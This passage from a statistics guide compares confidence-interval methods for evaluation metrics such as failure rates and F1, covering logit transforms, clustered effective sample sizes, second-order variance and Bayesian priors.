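The logit transform needs only T and its standard error, so it is much simpler than ABC. It works well when the metric lies strictly between 0 and 1, there are at least a few failures and a few successes, and most of the asymmetry comes from the limits at 0 and 1. Failure rates, F1 and AUROC usually meet these conditions. An analyst can check this by calculating c and b/σ for the transformed metric. For F1, they shrink in magnitude from −0.038 to 0.013, so little curvature is left to correct.

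The transform doesn't suit differences between two systems, which can be negative, or averages of costs and severity scores that have no upper limit. A poorly chosen transform can also make the interval worse. DiCiccio and Efron note that BCa gives equivalent bounds on any scale, so the analyst doesn't have to find a good one. ABC or BCa is therefore better for a difference in F1 or a skewed average cost.

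### Effective sample size for related items

Binomial intervals assume independent items, but an evaluator can adapt them to clusters by replacing n with an effective sample size:

n_eff = p(1 − p) / Var = n / design effect

where Var is the clustered variance of the failure rate. To allow for a small number of clusters, the evaluator multiplies n_eff by (1.96/t)², with t from the t distribution, and puts the result into Wilson's formula or the Agresti–Coull formula.

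Anglin tested this on simulated texts from different people. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, and the correlation between texts from the same person was about 0.11. The table shows coverage with 20 people and about 30 texts per person, except that the figure in the first row is for samples of 5 to 50 people.

| Method | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, all texts independent | about 65% |
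| Agresti–Coull with effective sample size | 93.0% |
| The same with the t correction | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 94.7% |

The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws texts within each person, which counts some of the variation twice, as with repeated runs. This widens the intervals, which here probably offsets the cluster bootstrap's tendency to make them too narrow. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide, and Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts.

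A sample without failures gives no information about the correlation ρ within clusters, so the evaluator has to take ρ from a similar evaluation. This applies, for example, to a sample of 300 items in 60 clusters of five with no failures.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 136 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

The last bound is valid for any dependence within clusters, because the failure rate can't be higher than the share of clusters with at least one failure. The others are approximate. When failures are concentrated in a few clusters, as in the rare-class simulations by Hong and colleagues, an effective sample size calculated from the data can be far too large.

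### Variance that the first-order formula misses

ABC corrects the shape and centre of the interval but keeps the first-order standard error. Li and Wu (2026), in *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Estimators with Second-Order Remainders*, examine cases where that standard error is itself wrong. They write the error of an estimate as the average of the items' population influence values plus a remainder R. If σ² is the variance of those influence values, the variance of the estimate is

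σ²/n + Var(R) + 2 Cov(average influence, R)

The first-order formula estimates only the first term. For smooth metrics built from a fixed number of averages, such as F1, the variance of the remainder, Var(R), shrinks faster than 1/n and soon becomes negligible. It can still matter when the metric depends on a fitted model whose number of parameters grows with the data.

In a simple case from Li and Wu, each of n items has two lists of p independent measurements, all with mean 0 and variance 1. The metric averages each measurement over the items, multiplies the averages in pairs, one from each list, and adds the products. The population influence values are all zero, but the metric has a variance of p/n². If p is a tenth of n, this equals 0.1/n, the same order as an ordinary sampling variance.

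Resampling doesn't reliably solve the problem. In this example, the infinitesimal jackknife calculated from the sample gives about 2p/n², twice the true variance, because the sample averages differ from zero by chance. A bootstrap gives about 3p/n², because each resample adds more of the same noise.

In Li and Wu's simulations of clustered medical trials, the first-order formula overestimated the variance in one design and underestimated it in another. When they added irrelevant variables, one for every ten training records, the formula overestimated the variance by a factor of 43 with 10 clusters and 84 with 100. The jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, did better but still overestimated it by a factor of 6 with 10 clusters and 31 with 30. In the other design, the analyst adjusted each cluster's results using that cluster's own data. The first-order formula gave about a fifth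 of the true variance, and coverage was 59% to 65%. The jackknife variance was only 5% to 23% too high.

This can happen when an evaluator adjusts a failure rate with a model that has many variables, or with a separate correction for every scenario. Using few parameters and fitting the correction on other clusters reduces the risk. A large gap between the closed-form variance and the leave-one-cluster-out variance is a warning sign, but it doesn't show which one is right.

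### Bayesian intervals and the prior

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was beforehand. With a uniform prior and x failures in n items, the posterior is a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and its 95th percentile is the upper bound. For no failures in 300 items, the upper bound is 0.99%, nearly identical to the exact bound.

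The standard objection is that the bound depends on the prior. Jeffreys's prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the bound to 0.64%. If the true rate were 0.65%, 14% of evaluations would have no failures, and this bound would be too low in all of them. A developer who claimed prior knowledge equivalent to 1,000 earlier items without a failure would get a bound of 0.23%.

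Bowyer and colleagues reply that they use uniform priors so that the data determine the interval. Their main simulation favours this choice because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried drawing the true accuracies from other distributions and fixing them at 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior didn't match the true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals were generally too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly with more data. Their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal intervals.

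The fixed rates were all less extreme than 1%. At a true failure rate of 1% with 100 items, the 95% interval from a uniform prior covers the true rate 92% of the time, and when it misses, it always lies above the true rate. This is acceptable for a safety bound on a single rate.

Uniform priors do much more harm when a model has many failure rates. Suppose 300 items cover 30 harm categories, with ten items each and no failures, and the evaluator gives every category its own uniform prior. The estimated failure rate in each category is then 1/12, or 8.3%, and the 95% interval for the average over categories runs from roughly 6% to 11%. The exact upper bound for the same average is 0.99%. The estimates are so high because the 30 separate priors together amount to a strong belief that the average failure rate is near 50%. A model that lets the categories share information avoids this, but it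 needs a prior for how much their failure rates differ.

The clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues has the same weakness when failures are very rare. The data then contain little information about the correlation within clusters, so the prior for that correlation largely determines the interval's width.

### Choosing an interval

For a single failure rate with independent items, the exact upper bound is a strong choice. It needs no prior, works with zero failures, and takes one line of code. Wilson's interval is slightly narrower and suits two-sided error bars on a chart. For clustered items, the evaluator can use either method with an effective sample size, or count clusters instead of items if there are no failures.

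If a metric has no binomial form and the data contain at least a few failures, a logit interval is usually adequate for a metric between 0 and 1, and ABC is adequate for a difference or an unbounded average. BCa is a reasonable alternative when the evaluator already has bootstrap code and can handle ties properly. The acceleration a helps the evaluator decide whether a correction is worthwhile. For an average, a = 0.015 lowers the coverage of a one-sided bound by about one percentage point.

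A Bayesian model is most useful when an evaluation has few clusters but relevant earlier results are available, because it can use those results and the other methods ignore them. The evaluator should state the prior and also report the bound under at least one prior that is more cautious. If the deployment decision depends on which prior is used, the evaluator needs more items.
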